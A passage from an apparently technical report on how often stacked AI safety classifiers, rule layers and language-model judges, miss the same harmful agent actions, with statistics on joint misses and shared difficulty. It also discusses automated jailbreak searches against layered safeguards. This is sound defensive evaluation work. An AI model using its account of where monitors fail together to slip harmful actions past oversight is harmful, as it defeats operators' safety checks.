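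The Jaccard overlap of two classifiers is the share of failures that involve both. Table A has 36 cases that at least one classifier missed, and Table B has 12. If the prior guess for the overlap can be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the estimate runs from 0.03% to 11% for Table A and from 0.08% to 23% for Table B. The upper estimates correspond to joint miss rates of 0.88% and 0.56%. They are averages under the least favourable prior in the range, and a 95% upper limit would be higher. Reducing the highest prior guess to 10% would lower Table B's upper estimate to 4.5%.

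A few joint misses don't imply a common cause, because two independent classifiers will sometimes miss the same case by coincidence. The engineering model, by contrast, attributes every joint failure to a common cause, because two independent machines almost never break at exactly the same moment.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang objects that the beta factor doesn't tell an operator how many layers a combination of safeguards is worth. His alternative is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate, if each had the geometric mean of the actual miss rates:

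multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate)

For two classifiers, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates, so an independent pair is worth exactly 2 layers. The two judges with 59 misses each and 29 in common are worth ln(0.0518)/ln(0.105) = 1.32 layers. The rule layer and the judge with 7 joint misses are worth 2.06 layers, because they share slightly fewer misses than expected under independence. A pair with Table B's miss rates and ten times as many joint misses as expected under independence is worth 1.45 layers. The formula for effective votes gave that pair a higher value, 1.8 out of 2.

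The value is lowest when the other classifier also misses everything the better one misses. This floor equals ln(lower miss rate)/ln(geometric mean miss rate), which is 1 when the miss rates are equal and rises as the difference between them grows. In one of Yang's collections, the rule layer missed over half of the harmful actions, and the floors for its pairs ranged from 1.54 to 1.73. A value of 1.75 for one of these pairs can indicate nearly complete overlap. Yang therefore reports the floor beside each value, and sometimes rescales the value so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence.

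When a is zero, the formula gives infinitely many layers. Replacing the observed joint miss rate with its upper limit gives a lower bound on the number of layers. If the classifiers' observed miss rates are taken as exact, the 0.75% limit gives at least 1.58 layers for Table A's pair and at least 1.17 for Table B's. As with the upper end of the exact interval, a developer shouldn't rank pairs by this bound.

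### Rules and judges on 560 harmful actions

Yang's preprint reports the most detailed measurement of this kind for agents' actions. He also developed the rule layer that he tested, so the origin of the test cases matters. The 560 actions labelled "block" come from three collections. The rules were tuned on the first, which has 129 actions. The project team wrote the second, which has 344, after freezing the rules, but then added rules when a case exposed a gap. The third has 87 actions, which concern cloud services and similar subjects that the rules do not target. The rule layer missed about 6% of the first two collections and 53% of the third.

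The judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). However, the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions contained a word that revealed the threat.

He calculated everything twice, once counting a referral to a human as a catch and once counting it as a miss. The exact intervals in the table come from the binomial distribution of the number of joint misses.

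| Pair | Joint misses (referral = catch) | Layers (exact 95% interval) | Joint misses (referral = miss) | Layers (exact 95% interval) | Bootstrap interval (referral = miss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 (1.39–2.47) | 10 | 1.88 (1.60–2.22) | 1.67–2.20 |
| Rules, Haiku | 9 | 1.94 (1.64–2.30) | 14 | 1.86 (1.60–2.16) | 1.67–2.14 |
| Rules, Opus | 7 | 2.06 (1.72–2.48) | 7 | 2.09 (1.75–2.53) | 1.83–2.53 |
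| Rules, Sonnet | 10 | 2.13 (1.81–2.51) | 14 | 2.03 (1.75–2.36) | 1.82–2.34 |
| Haiku, Opus | 29 | 1.32 (1.16–1.49) | 35 | 1.32 (1.17–1.48) | 1.24–1.41 |
| Haiku, Sonnet | 43 | 1.28 (1.13–1.43) | 52 | 1.30 (1.16–1.46) | 1.23–1.38 |
| Opus, Sonnet | 49 | 1.21 (1.08–1.36) | 53 | 1.22 (1.09–1.36) | 1.16–1.27 |
| GPT-5.5, Haiku | 6 | 1.40 (1.16–1.70) | 31 | 1.34 (1.18–1.52) | 1.25–1.44 |
| GPT-5.5, Opus | 6 | 1.40 (1.16–1.70) | 27 | 1.34 (1.18–1.52) | 1.25–1.45 |
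| GPT-5.5, Sonnet | 5 | 1.57 (1.29–1.94) | 32 | 1.44 (1.27–1.63) | 1.35–1.55 |

Under both definitions, every pair of the rule layer and a judge is worth more layers than any pair of judges. Phi is also lower for the rule pairs, ranging from −0.03 to 0.05 when referrals count as misses, compared with 0.33 to 0.60 for the judge pairs. After correction for testing ten pairs, Fisher's test found significant dependence in all six judge pairs and in none of the four rule pairs. All four judges together were worth only 1.65 layers. Adding the rule layer raised that to 2.77, but this figure is imprecise because it rests on only 2 joint misses among the 560 actions.

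The definition of a miss matters most for GPT-5.5, which made 47 referrals. When referrals count as catches, its pairs with other judges have phi values of 0.15 to 0.25, so it looks like a less dependent judge from a different company. Counting them as misses raises the lowest value for any pair of judges to 0.33. Yang found five conclusions that changed with the definition. In all five, counting referrals as catches favoured the judge that referred the most.

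Whether the intervals separate the rule pairs from the judge pairs depends on the method. When referrals count as misses, the bootstrap intervals overlap in none of the 24 comparisons between the four rule pairs and the six judge pairs, and the exact intervals overlap in two. When referrals count as catches, the bootstrap intervals overlap in 5 comparisons and the exact intervals in 10. The exact method treats the miss rates as fixed. The bootstrap resamples whole cases, so a sample with more joint misses also tends to have higher miss rates, and the two changes partly cancel. This probably explains why the bootstrap intervals are clearly narrower for the judge pairs, which share many misses. The bootstrap is less reliable when joint misses are scarce. For combinations with two joint misses, 13.7% of the resamples had no joint misses and therefore gave no finite number of layers.

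In the collection of 129 actions, none of the four rule pairs had a joint miss. Yang's two-sided method gives an upper limit of 2.8% on the joint miss rate, which implies lower bounds of 1.39 to 1.56 layers when referrals count as misses. These bounds are above all the judge pairs' estimates, which range from 1.17 to 1.31, but the intervals overlap in 22 of the 24 comparisons. Calculations from the published figures suggest that independence would produce roughly one joint miss for each rule pair, so a count of zero would be quite ordinary, as it is in Table A. The rules had also been tuned on these same actions.

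The evidence for near-independence is weaker than the pooled results suggest. On each of the other two collections, nearly all the intervals overlap. Yang estimated one odds ratio for each of the four rule pairs across the three collections, without pooling their cases. None was significantly above 1, but all four were between 1.7 and 4.0, which suggests that the paired rules tend to miss the same cases.

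The contrast between rules and judges held up in several checks. Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the Claude models, including Sonnet 4.6, which missed 21 actions compared with 95 for Sonnet 5. With referrals counted as misses, the rule pairs were still worth 1.88 to 2.18 layers and the judge pairs 1.20 to 1.37. A judge from another company, DeepSeek, was worth 1.83 layers when paired with the rules but only 1.26 to 1.34 when paired with the other judges, so choosing judges from different companies helped little.

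The contrast was smaller on code snippets from another research team. Each classifier missed most of the 558 snippets that all of them judged. On the scale from complete overlap to independence, the rule pairs scored 0.43 to 0.49 and the judge pairs scored 0.11 to 0.19. Some of this dependence may arise because certain snippets are hard for all the classifiers.

Yang also found a case where improving a classifier added no safety. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught no action that any group of three judges had let through. On the cloud collection, the joint misses with each judge stayed the same while the number of equivalent layers fell, in one case from 2.05 to 1.88. The measure fell only because the rule layer's miss rate had improved, so it is a poor guide to whether an upgrade was worthwhile. An operator should instead count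 the joint misses before and after the upgrade.

### Showing independence

Fisher's test found no significant dependence between the misses of the rules and those of GPT-5.5 when referrals counted as catches. But the 90% interval for their odds ratio ran from 0.31 to 10.0, which includes the odds ratio of 8.6 for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, a pair that clearly shares misses. The data therefore could not rule out that the rules and GPT-5.5 are as dependent as that pair.

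Unlike a test of independence, an equivalence test assumes that the dependence is unacceptable unless the data show otherwise. The tester first chooses a margin, the strongest dependence that would still be acceptable. The pair passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the dependence lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each at the 5% level.

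The margin should depend on how much harm the operator can tolerate. For Yang's rules and Opus, an odds ratio of 2 would mean about 13 joint misses instead of 7.9. At Table B's miss rates, it would raise the joint miss rate from 0.0225% to only 0.044%. An operator who could accept 0.1% might allow an odds ratio of about 5. The tester has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because almost any pair passes if the margin is wide enough.

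Yang's main margin was an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2. He registered it after analysing an earlier set of judgements but before collecting the new ones, and kept it although one known odds ratio, 2.19, was already outside. No rule pair passed:

| Rules paired with | 90% interval (referral = catch) | 90% interval (referral = miss) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.31–10.0 | 0.70–2.74 |
| Haiku | 0.56–2.32 | 0.81–2.61 |
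| Opus | 0.37–1.79 | 0.34–1.62 |
| Sonnet | 0.36–1.35 | 0.51–1.59 |

The interval for Sonnet in the last column does fit, with a p-value of 0.046, but correcting for testing four pairs raised the p-value to 0.184.

With referrals counted as catches, three of the four pairs could not have passed even if their estimated odds ratio had been exactly 1. Under independence, the standard error of the log odds ratio is approximately

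1 / √[n p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

For the rules and GPT-5.5, this is 1.05, so an interval centred on 1 would run from about 0.18 to 5.6. For the rules and Opus, it would run from 0.51 to 1.94, which barely fits, and the exact interval is slightly wider. Only Sonnet missed enough actions for the interval to fit with some room.

A table with no joint miss can never pass a margin with a lower end above 0, because its interval always starts at 0. The margin's lower end doesn't matter for safety, since sharing fewer misses than chance predicts does no harm, so a one-sided test requires only that the interval's upper end be below 2. Tables A and B fail this test too, with upper ends of 4.0 and 50. By the approximation above, an independent pair would need about 7,100 harmful cases at Table A's miss rates, and 59,000 at Table B's, for an 80% chance of passing.

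Testing the joint miss rate directly usually takes fewer cases than testing independence. An operator who can accept a rate of 0.1% needs 2,995 harmful cases without a joint miss, and an independent pair with Table B's miss rates would pass this test about half the time. Passing wouldn't establish independence, but the operator may not need it.

Yang also registered a looser margin, a phi between −0.30 and 0.30. He based it on the smallest phi that Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues had found among seven stacked defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. All four rule pairs passed. As a control, he ran the six judge pairs through the same test. He had stated in advance that if a clearly dependent pair also passed, the test could not be used to establish independence. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet passed despite an odds ratio of 8.6, so the rule pairs'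 results do not establish that they are independent.

This is possible because the two miss rates limit how large phi can be. With referrals counted as catches, GPT-5.5 missed 8 of the 560 actions and Sonnet missed 95, including 5 that GPT-5.5 also missed. Their phi was 0.15. Even if Sonnet had missed all 8 of GPT-5.5's misses, phi would have been only 0.27, still inside the margin.

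## Shared difficulty and what it does to the table

Two classifiers can miss independently within both the easy cases and the hard cases, yet miss together far more often than the product of their overall miss rates would imply. This happens when both do worse on the same kind of case.

Suppose a test set contains 360 easy harmful cases, of which each classifier misses 1%, and 40 hard ones, of which each misses 40%. The average counts are:

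| | Cases | Misses by each classifier | Joint misses | E | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 360 | 3.6 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 1 |
| **Hard** | 40 | 16 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 1 |
| **All** | 400 | 19.6 | 6.4 | 0.96 | 13.6 |

Each classifier misses 4.9% of the 400 cases, so multiplying the pooled miss rates gives an expected 0.96 joint misses, but the true average is 6.4. On average, 16 of the first classifier's 19.6 misses are hard cases, which the second classifier also often misses, so the second misses 33% of what the first missed. The pair is worth 1.37 multiplication-equivalent layers, within the range of 1.22 to 1.44 that Yang measured for pairs of language-model judges when referrals counted as misses. Those judges could have produced such figures just by struggling with the same difficult actions, without sharing any other flaw.

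### The covariance of the two miss probabilities

Two classifiers miss case x with probabilities m₁(x) and m₂(x). Their overall miss rates, p₁ and p₂, are the averages of m₁ and m₂ over all cases. If the classifiers miss independently on each case, both miss x with probability m₁(x)m₂(x), and the joint miss rate is the average of this product over all cases.

The covariance of m₁ and m₂ is the average of (m₁ − p₁)(m₂ − p₂). Multiplying out the brackets gives the average of m₁m₂, minus p₁p₂. Rearranging,

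joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂)

In the example, the joint miss rate of 1.61% is the sum of the product of the two miss rates (0.24%) and the covariance (1.37%). In a test of 400 cases, the product contributes 0.96 expected joint misses and the covariance contributes 5.48.

Ghanem uses the same identity and credits the idea behind it to Eckhardt and Lee, who argued in 1985 that the covariance is positive even for programs written separately, because some inputs are hard for everyone. If both miss probabilities, m₁ and m₂, rise with difficulty, the covariance can't be negative. Between any two cases picked at random, the difference in m₁ and the difference in m₂ never have opposite signs, so their product is never negative, and the average of that product is twice the covariance. The covariance is zero if one classifier is equally likely to miss every case.

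Many classifiers, however, always give the same verdict on the same input. For them, m₁(x) and m₂(x) are 0 or 1 for each exact input, and the covariance just restates the dependence in the pooled table. The identity explains that dependence only if x stands for a kind of input, such as requests in a particular language, or if the probabilities are averages over the classifiers that a developer might have trained.

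The covariance also depends on the mix of cases. If half of the 400 cases were hard, the same two classifiers would miss together 1.9 times as often as independence predicts, instead of 6.7 times. A developer who fills a test set with hard cases will therefore collect more joint misses but may find weaker dependence.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this question decades ago with N-version programming, in which several people separately write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The calculations behind it usually assumed that the versions would fail independently.

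Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered the same faults out of every version. Developers face this problem when they tune two classifiers on one collection of harmful cases, because they remove the joint misses in that collection but not necessarily those elsewhere.

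All 27 versions then ran on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson wrote, in a passage Ganssle quotes on his engineering blog, that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". When they asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

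Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes it as a test of one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. A second version can still be useful when that hypothesis is rejected, as can a second classifier when the odds ratio is above 1.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They combined 23 language models with several coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

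Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, but independent failures would have brought the group average below one. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each. A group could fail only on the 429 inputs where at least two programs were wrong, so nearly all of the failing groups must have failed on nearly the same inputs. Shared difficulty can be this concentrated, and a test set that happened to omit those inputs would have made the programs look almost independent.

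In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for extremely reliable software. As in Table B, there are too few failures to measure how often they coincide.

### When different methods find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same cases are hard for both programs. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in 1989 and showed, as Ghanem reports, that programs built by deliberately different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If one method tends to fail on cases where the other succeeds, the covariance is negative.

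Suppose the first classifier in the example is paired with a different one, which misses 5% of the 360 cases that are easy for the first and 1% of the 40 that are hard for it. The new partner's overall miss rate is 4.6%, compared with 4.9% for the old one. If the two classifiers' misses were independent, they would have 0.90 joint misses on average. The actual average is 0.34, about a nineteenth of the original pair's.

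A pair such as a rule layer and a language model could plausibly have a negative covariance, because text patterns and a model's judgement fail for different reasons. But different reasons for failure don't guarantee this, since an action can be worded in a way that no rule anticipates and also be hard for a model to recognise as harmful.

### Combining tables from easy and hard cases

Stratification is the usual way to separate dependence from shared difficulty. The tester divides the cases into groups (strata) of similar difficulty and makes a fourfold table for each. The Mantel–Haenszel method, published in 1959 for studies of disease, combines the tables into one common odds ratio:

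common odds ratio = Σ(aᵢdᵢ/nᵢ) / Σ(bᵢcᵢ/nᵢ)

The subscript i labels the group, and each sum runs over all groups. With the average counts in the original example, both sums equal 2.34, so the common odds ratio is 1, compared with 13.6 for the pooled table.

Because the formula adds the products before dividing, an empty cell in one group needs no continuity correction. metafor's *Comparison of the Mantel-Haenszel Method in Different Software* gives an example from 18 trials of catheters treated to prevent infection. In six trials, nobody with a treated catheter was infected, and in one of those six, nobody in the comparison group was infected either. The original counts give a common odds ratio of 0.299. Three other programs, including RevMan, give 0.317 because by default they add a half to the counts in trials with a zero in one group.

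A group in which either classifier misses nothing adds zero to both sums, so it has no effect on the estimate. This limits how finely a tester can divide the cases when the classifiers rarely miss. Cases in narrower groups are more equal in difficulty, but fewer of those groups contain at least one miss by each classifier. If every group held a single case, both sums would be zero and the odds ratio would be undefined.

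Stratifying by source can also reveal dependence that pooling had hidden. Yang's odds ratios across his three collections are common odds ratios of this kind. With referrals counted as catches, some of them are:

| Pair | Pooled odds ratio | Common odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, Opus | 0.86 | 2.2 |
| Rules, Sonnet | 0.72 | 1.7 |
| Haiku, Opus | 15.2 | 12.8 |
| Opus, Sonnet | 48.5 | 43.4 |

Controlling for collection lowers the judges' odds ratios only slightly, so differences between the collections explain little of the judges' dependence. For the rules and Opus, it raises the odds ratio from below 1 to above 1. The rules missed 46 of the 87 actions in the cloud collection, while Yang's correlations imply that Opus missed only one of the 87. On the other 473 actions, the rules missed 29 and Opus missed 58. Pooling therefore mixes a collection that is hard for the rules with two that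 are harder for Opus, which produces the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller described. Yang counted 7 joint misses, compared with the 7.9 predicted by independence in the pooled data and, by my calculation, only about 4 predicted by independence within each collection.

This is only weak evidence of dependence, but it changes how to interpret the pooled result. An operator whose traffic resembles all three collections together would benefit from the rules and Opus having different weaknesses. If the traffic resembles a single collection, the operator might find that the two share more misses than expected.

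### An empty cell when the tester knows which cases are hard

The Mantel–Haenszel estimate is 0 for Tables A and B however the tester divides the cases, because a table with no joint miss has none in any group. Stratification can still change what that zero means. Suppose that 40 of the 400 cases are hard and that most of the misses fall among them:

| | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on the 40 hard cases | 16 and 13 | 5 and 5 |
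| Misses on the 360 easy cases | 4 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| E, pooled | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| E, summed over the groups | 5.2 | 0.63 |
| Chance of no joint miss, pooled | 43% | 91% |
| Chance of no joint miss, by group | 0.02% | 49% |
| Exact 95% interval for the odds ratio, pooled | 0 to 5.1 | 0 to 68 |
| Exact 95% interval for the common odds ratio | 0 to 0.30 | 0 to 8.7 |

(For the last row, the tester calculates S(ψ) for each group, multiplies the two, and finds the odds ratio at which the product is 40.)

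In Table A, the classifiers missed 40% and 33% of the hard cases but never missed the same one. That would be strong evidence that they complement each other, although there is no sign of it in the pooled table. Table B would still be inconclusive, but its upper limit would fall from 68 to 8.7. The 95% limit on the joint miss rate would stay at 0.75% for both tables.

The difficulty labels must not come from the two classifiers' own misses. Suppose the tester of Table A called a case hard if either classifier had missed it. There would be 36 hard cases, with E = 20 × 16/36 = 8.9 expected joint misses but none observed. The classifiers would appear to complement each other perfectly, but only because of how the tester chose the group.

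### Measuring seven layered safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured difficulty separately from the safeguards in their study of seven layers around a language model. They used automated searches for prompts that would get the model to fulfil 100 harmful requests, and counted an attempt as a success if the model's reply was harmful. They distinguish three quantities that researchers might all call joint failure:

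| Quantity | What the attacker does | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | Writes a separate prompt for each safeguard | Phi from 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Prompt-level co-failure | Sends both safeguards the same prompt | Phi from 0.02 to 1.00 |
| Assembled-stack residual | Attacks all the safeguards at once | 57% success, compared with 47% predicted |

(The first and last results leave out the guard model, which blocked nearly everything in the main experiment.)

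Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times on the model with no safeguard to find out how much of the apparent shared weakness, a phi of 0.49 to 0.65, came from the safeguards. Successes in these runs had an average pairwise phi of 0.62. Only five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded that baseline, by at most 0.026, while the three estimates averaged to get the baseline differed by up to 0.094. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two safeguards fail together more than two undefended runs do.

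The guard model's pairs had much lower phi values, from 0.01 to 0.11, but this doesn't mean that its failures were independent of the others'. The guard model let through 3% of attacks, and the likelihood filter, which looks for improbable text, let through 72%. The highest phi those rates allow is 0.11, and this pair's was 0.110, so nearly everything that got past the guard model probably also got past the filter. But only about three attacks per run got past the guard model, so even complete overlap is weak evidence of dependence.

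A fourfold table should count co-failures at the prompt level, but here those counts mostly reflected safeguards that did nothing. The likelihood filter and one of the probes blocked none of 800 shared prompts, and each had a phi of 1.00 with the other and with the undefended model. Alotaibi and Ahmed sensibly recommend including a run without safeguards in any such comparison.

They obtained the 47% prediction for the stack by attacking six safeguards separately and counting the requests that succeeded against all of them. They attribute the shortfall to interactions between the safeguards, but chance variation between attacks probably explains part of it. With no safeguard, a single run succeeded on 74% of requests, and a phi of 0.62 between runs implies that two runs would both succeed on only about 67%. For three of the four pairs of safeguards that they attacked together, the predictions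 were 65% to 67% and the measured rates were 72% to 76%, about the gap one would expect if the safeguards had no effect. A request that has to succeed in six separate attacks has even more chances to fail by bad luck.

### How much of the association is difficulty

Alotaibi and Ahmed used each request's success rate against the undefended model as its difficulty score. After they adjusted for this score, the mean phi for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a 71% reduction. They also fitted a model in which the log odds of success are the sum of one term for the safeguard and one for the request. The request terms had a standard deviation of 2.73, so a request one standard deviation more vulnerable than another had about 15 times the odds of succeeding. If the safeguards shared only difficulty, this model would predict a phi of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

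The 71% share fell to 48% with a different attack method and to 34% with a better protected model. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the share depends on test conditions, but measurement error could also have reduced it. On the better protected model, the undefended attack succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests, and the phi between repeated runs averaged 0.30. A difficulty score based on such unstable results can't remove all the effects of difficulty.

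Yang had no undefended run to use, so he scored each harmful action by the share of other classifiers that missed it, leaving out the pair under study. The table gives the share of the judges' excess joint misses that each score attributed to difficulty:

| Classifiers used for the score | Referral = catch | Referral = miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rule layer | 31.8% | 48.1% |

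The rule layer's misses contain little information about which actions are hard for a judge, so including them dilutes the score and lowers the estimate. Yang concludes that his data cannot determine the share.

The invented example with 360 easy and 40 hard cases shows how large this error can be. Difficulty explains all the excess joint misses there, so a perfect measure of difficulty would give an estimate of 100%. Scoring difficulty by whether one other classifier of the same kind missed the case would give 29%, and using two such classifiers, as in Yang's first row, would give 47%. His 53.9% is therefore compatible with difficulty explaining all the excess joint misses in his data.

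The adjustment can also remove too much. If all the judges learned the same blind spot from similar training data, the judges used for scoring would miss the same cases. Those cases would then count as hard, and the adjustment would remove the effect of a shared flaw that a differently trained judge might not have. These data can't distinguish difficulty for language models from a flaw common to them, but an outside measure, such as how often people misjudge the same cases, would help.

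Yang also looked for a specific shared flaw by marking actions whose text concealed a command. Two judges missed these actions together less often than they missed other actions of equal difficulty, the opposite of what he had expected. This result is tentative because the actions marked under his narrower definition included at most three joint misses.

### Joint misses on easy cases

A joint miss on an easy case is stronger evidence of a shared flaw than a joint miss on a hard one. In the example, two independent classifiers would both miss a given hard case 16% of the time, but a given easy case 0.01% of the time.

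Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, turn this idea into an index for pairs of language models. They define a question's difficulty d as the share of other models that answer it wrongly, then use logistic regression to estimate each model's chance of error at that difficulty. The index for a pair is the average over all questions of

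(1 − d)^w × (Y₁Y₂ − m₁m₂)

Y₁ and Y₂ are 1 if the models were wrong and 0 if they were right, and m₁ and m₂ are their estimated chances of error. The first bracket gives easy cases more weight, and the researcher sets w to control how much. The second bracket is the joint error minus its expected value. With w = 1, a joint miss on an easy case in the example adds 0.99 to the total before averaging, and one on a hard case adds 0.50. The expected index is zero if errors are independent at every level of difficulty. To test a pair for significance, Kuai and colleagues simulate independent errors with the same m₁ and m₂.

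Among 18 models from six families, pairs with a higher index were also more likely to approve each other's wrong answers when one acted as a judge, with correlations of 0.51 on one set of questions and 0.44 on another. This suggests the index measures something real, though it doesn't identify the cause.

The index would be harder to use with good safety classifiers. Nearly every case would have a difficulty of zero because the other classifiers catch it, and joint misses on such cases would be very rare. The example averages 0.036 of these misses per test, or about one in every 28 tests. A tester who finds one should first check that the case is harmful, because a harmless case labelled harmful by mistake would also look like an easy case that both classifiers missed.

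### Whether to adjust for difficulty

An operator deploying two classifiers is exposed to all of the dependence between their failures, whatever its cause. In the example, about 161 of every 10,000 harmful cases get past both classifiers. An operator who relied on the adjusted odds ratio of 1 and multiplied the miss rates would expect 24. Adjustment also hides the hard cases, which account for over 99% of the joint misses. The index that Kuai and colleagues propose is unsuitable for this purpose too, because it gives those cases less weight.

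Even the total dependence holds only for one mix of cases. If an attacker sent only hard cases, 16% of them would get past both classifiers, ten times the rate in the test. The odds ratio in that traffic would be 1, so the operator would find that the failures were independent, even though the system was much less safe.

A designer choosing a second classifier has a better reason to adjust for difficulty, because the pooled odds ratio can't show why two classifiers fail together. If they do so only because some cases are hard for any classifier, replacing one with another of similar ability will achieve little, and the designer should work on the hard cases instead. If they still fail together on equally difficult cases, they may share something the designer can change, such as training data or a prompt.

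But the adjusted odds ratio can also mislead the designer, because it leaves out whether the same cases are hard for both classifiers. In the example, the original partner and the one with the opposite weaknesses both have an adjusted odds ratio of 1, but the first classifier has 6.4 joint misses with the original partner and 0.34 with the other. The designer should use adjustment to diagnose a pair, and choose between candidates by counting what each one catches.

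Yang took each of the four possible groups of three judges and counted the harmful actions that all three missed but the rule layer or the remaining judge caught. He summed the counts over the four groups, so the same action can count more than once. With referrals counted as misses, the rule layer caught 86 and the remaining judge caught 22. With referrals counted as catches, the totals were 31 and 21, and 22 of the rule layer's 31 came from the one group that didn't include GPT-5.5.

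## Data that say more than the four counts

A developer who tests two classifiers usually has more data than the four counts. Most classifiers calculate a score for each case and flag the case if the score reaches a threshold, but the counts record only whether each score reached it. The developer can also choose which cases to run through the second classifier and which to have people label.

### Relaxing both thresholds

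Raising a classifier's threshold makes it miss more harmful cases. In Table B, each classifier misses 6 of 400 harmful cases, so the expected number of joint misses under independence is 0.09. If the developer raises both thresholds until each classifier misses 40 cases, the expected number rises to 40 × 40/400 = 4. The developer doesn't need new runs, because the stored scores show which cases each classifier would have missed.

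Suppose 12 of the 400 cases score below both relaxed thresholds, so that b = 28, c = 28 and d = 332. The odds ratio is 5.1, with an approximate 95% interval from 2.3 to 11, whereas Table B's exact interval ran from 0 to 68. The classifiers clearly share misses when each misses 10% of cases, but the operator will run them at thresholds where each misses 1.5%.

The developer can extrapolate back to those thresholds only if cases that score just below the relaxed thresholds fail for much the same reasons as cases that score far below them. The developer must also know how dependence changes as the thresholds tighten, and different measures of it can't all stay constant. If the odds ratio stays at 5.1, for example, the conditional miss rate (the share of the first classifier's misses that the second also misses) has to fall from 30% to 7%.

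The method needs a graded score from both classifiers. A rule layer that either matches a pattern or doesn't has no threshold to relax.

### The tetrachoric correlation

The correlation between the scores themselves is one candidate for the quantity that stays constant. In 1900, Karl Pearson proposed treating a fourfold table as if it came from two normally distributed scores, each cut at a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation these hidden scores would need to produce the table. De Leeuw (2009) sets out the calculation in *Tetrachoric Correlations and the Pearson Package*. The two miss rates fix the thresholds, and the joint miss rate then determines the correlation, because raising the correlation always raises the joint miss rate.

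The *tetrachoric* entry in the manual for the statistics program Stata shows why this can be useful. It simulates 1,000 pairs of scores with a true correlation of 0.4 and sorts each score into one of two categories. Phi for the resulting table is 0.13, but the tetrachoric correlation is 0.39. For the relaxed table above, phi is 0.22 and the tetrachoric correlation is 0.46.

Without the relaxed thresholds, the tetrachoric correlation fails on Tables A and B as Yule's Q did. It is −1 for any table where *a* is the only empty cell. If one classifier misses nothing, a row or column is empty, and every correlation from −1 to 1 fits equally well.

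R Documentation's *tetrachoric* describes a function that makes the familiar repair of replacing an empty cell with 0.5, and Stata has an option that does the same while keeping the row and column totals. With the totals kept, the estimate is −0.10 for Table A and 0.34 for Table B, so the better classifiers again look more dependent because of the added 0.5. Stata also has a fast approximation, which gives 0.62 for Table B instead of 0.34. According to the manual, this approximation may be inaccurate when the categories are very unequal in size.

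When real scores are available, a developer can check the normal assumption, at least at thresholds with enough joint misses to count.

### Tail dependence

Statisticians who study floods and market crashes also need to know whether two quantities tend to be extreme together, and they too have few joint extremes to count. Applied to classifiers, their main distinction is between scores with tail dependence, where the conditional miss rate levels off above zero as both thresholds tighten and the miss rates approach zero, and asymptotically independent scores, where it falls to zero. Classifiers with asymptotically independent scores may still share far more misses than chance predicts at any threshold an operator would use.

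Normally distributed scores are asymptotically independent for any correlation below 1. With a correlation of 0.46, the conditional miss rate is 30% when each classifier misses 10% of cases, 22% when each misses 5%, and 13% when each misses 1.5%.

Anthony Ledford and Jonathan Tawn devised a way to describe the speed of this fall in *Statistics for near independence in multivariate extreme values* (1996), because existing methods worked badly for variables that are close to independent. Suppose both classifiers have the same miss rate q, and call the joint miss rate J. For small q, their model is roughly

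J = constant × q^(1/η)

The exponent 1/η is 2 under independence, where J = q², and 1 if both classifiers miss the same cases. In 1999 Stuart Coles, Janet Heffernan and Tawn put this on a scale like that of a correlation:

Coles coefficient = 2 ln q / ln J − 1

Strictly, the coefficient is the limit of this expression as q approaches zero, but a developer can calculate the expression at any threshold that produces at least one joint miss.

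This is Yang's measure of multiplication-equivalent layers in another form. When the miss rates are equal, their geometric mean is q, so the number of layers is m = ln J / ln q. Therefore ln q / ln J = 1/m, and

Coles coefficient = 2/m − 1

The coefficient is 0 for an independent pair (m = 2) and 1 for a completely redundant pair (m = 1). Yang's two judges, with 59 misses each, had an m of 1.32, which gives a coefficient of 0.52. An empty cell is a problem for the coefficient too, because if J is zero, m is infinite and the coefficient is −1.

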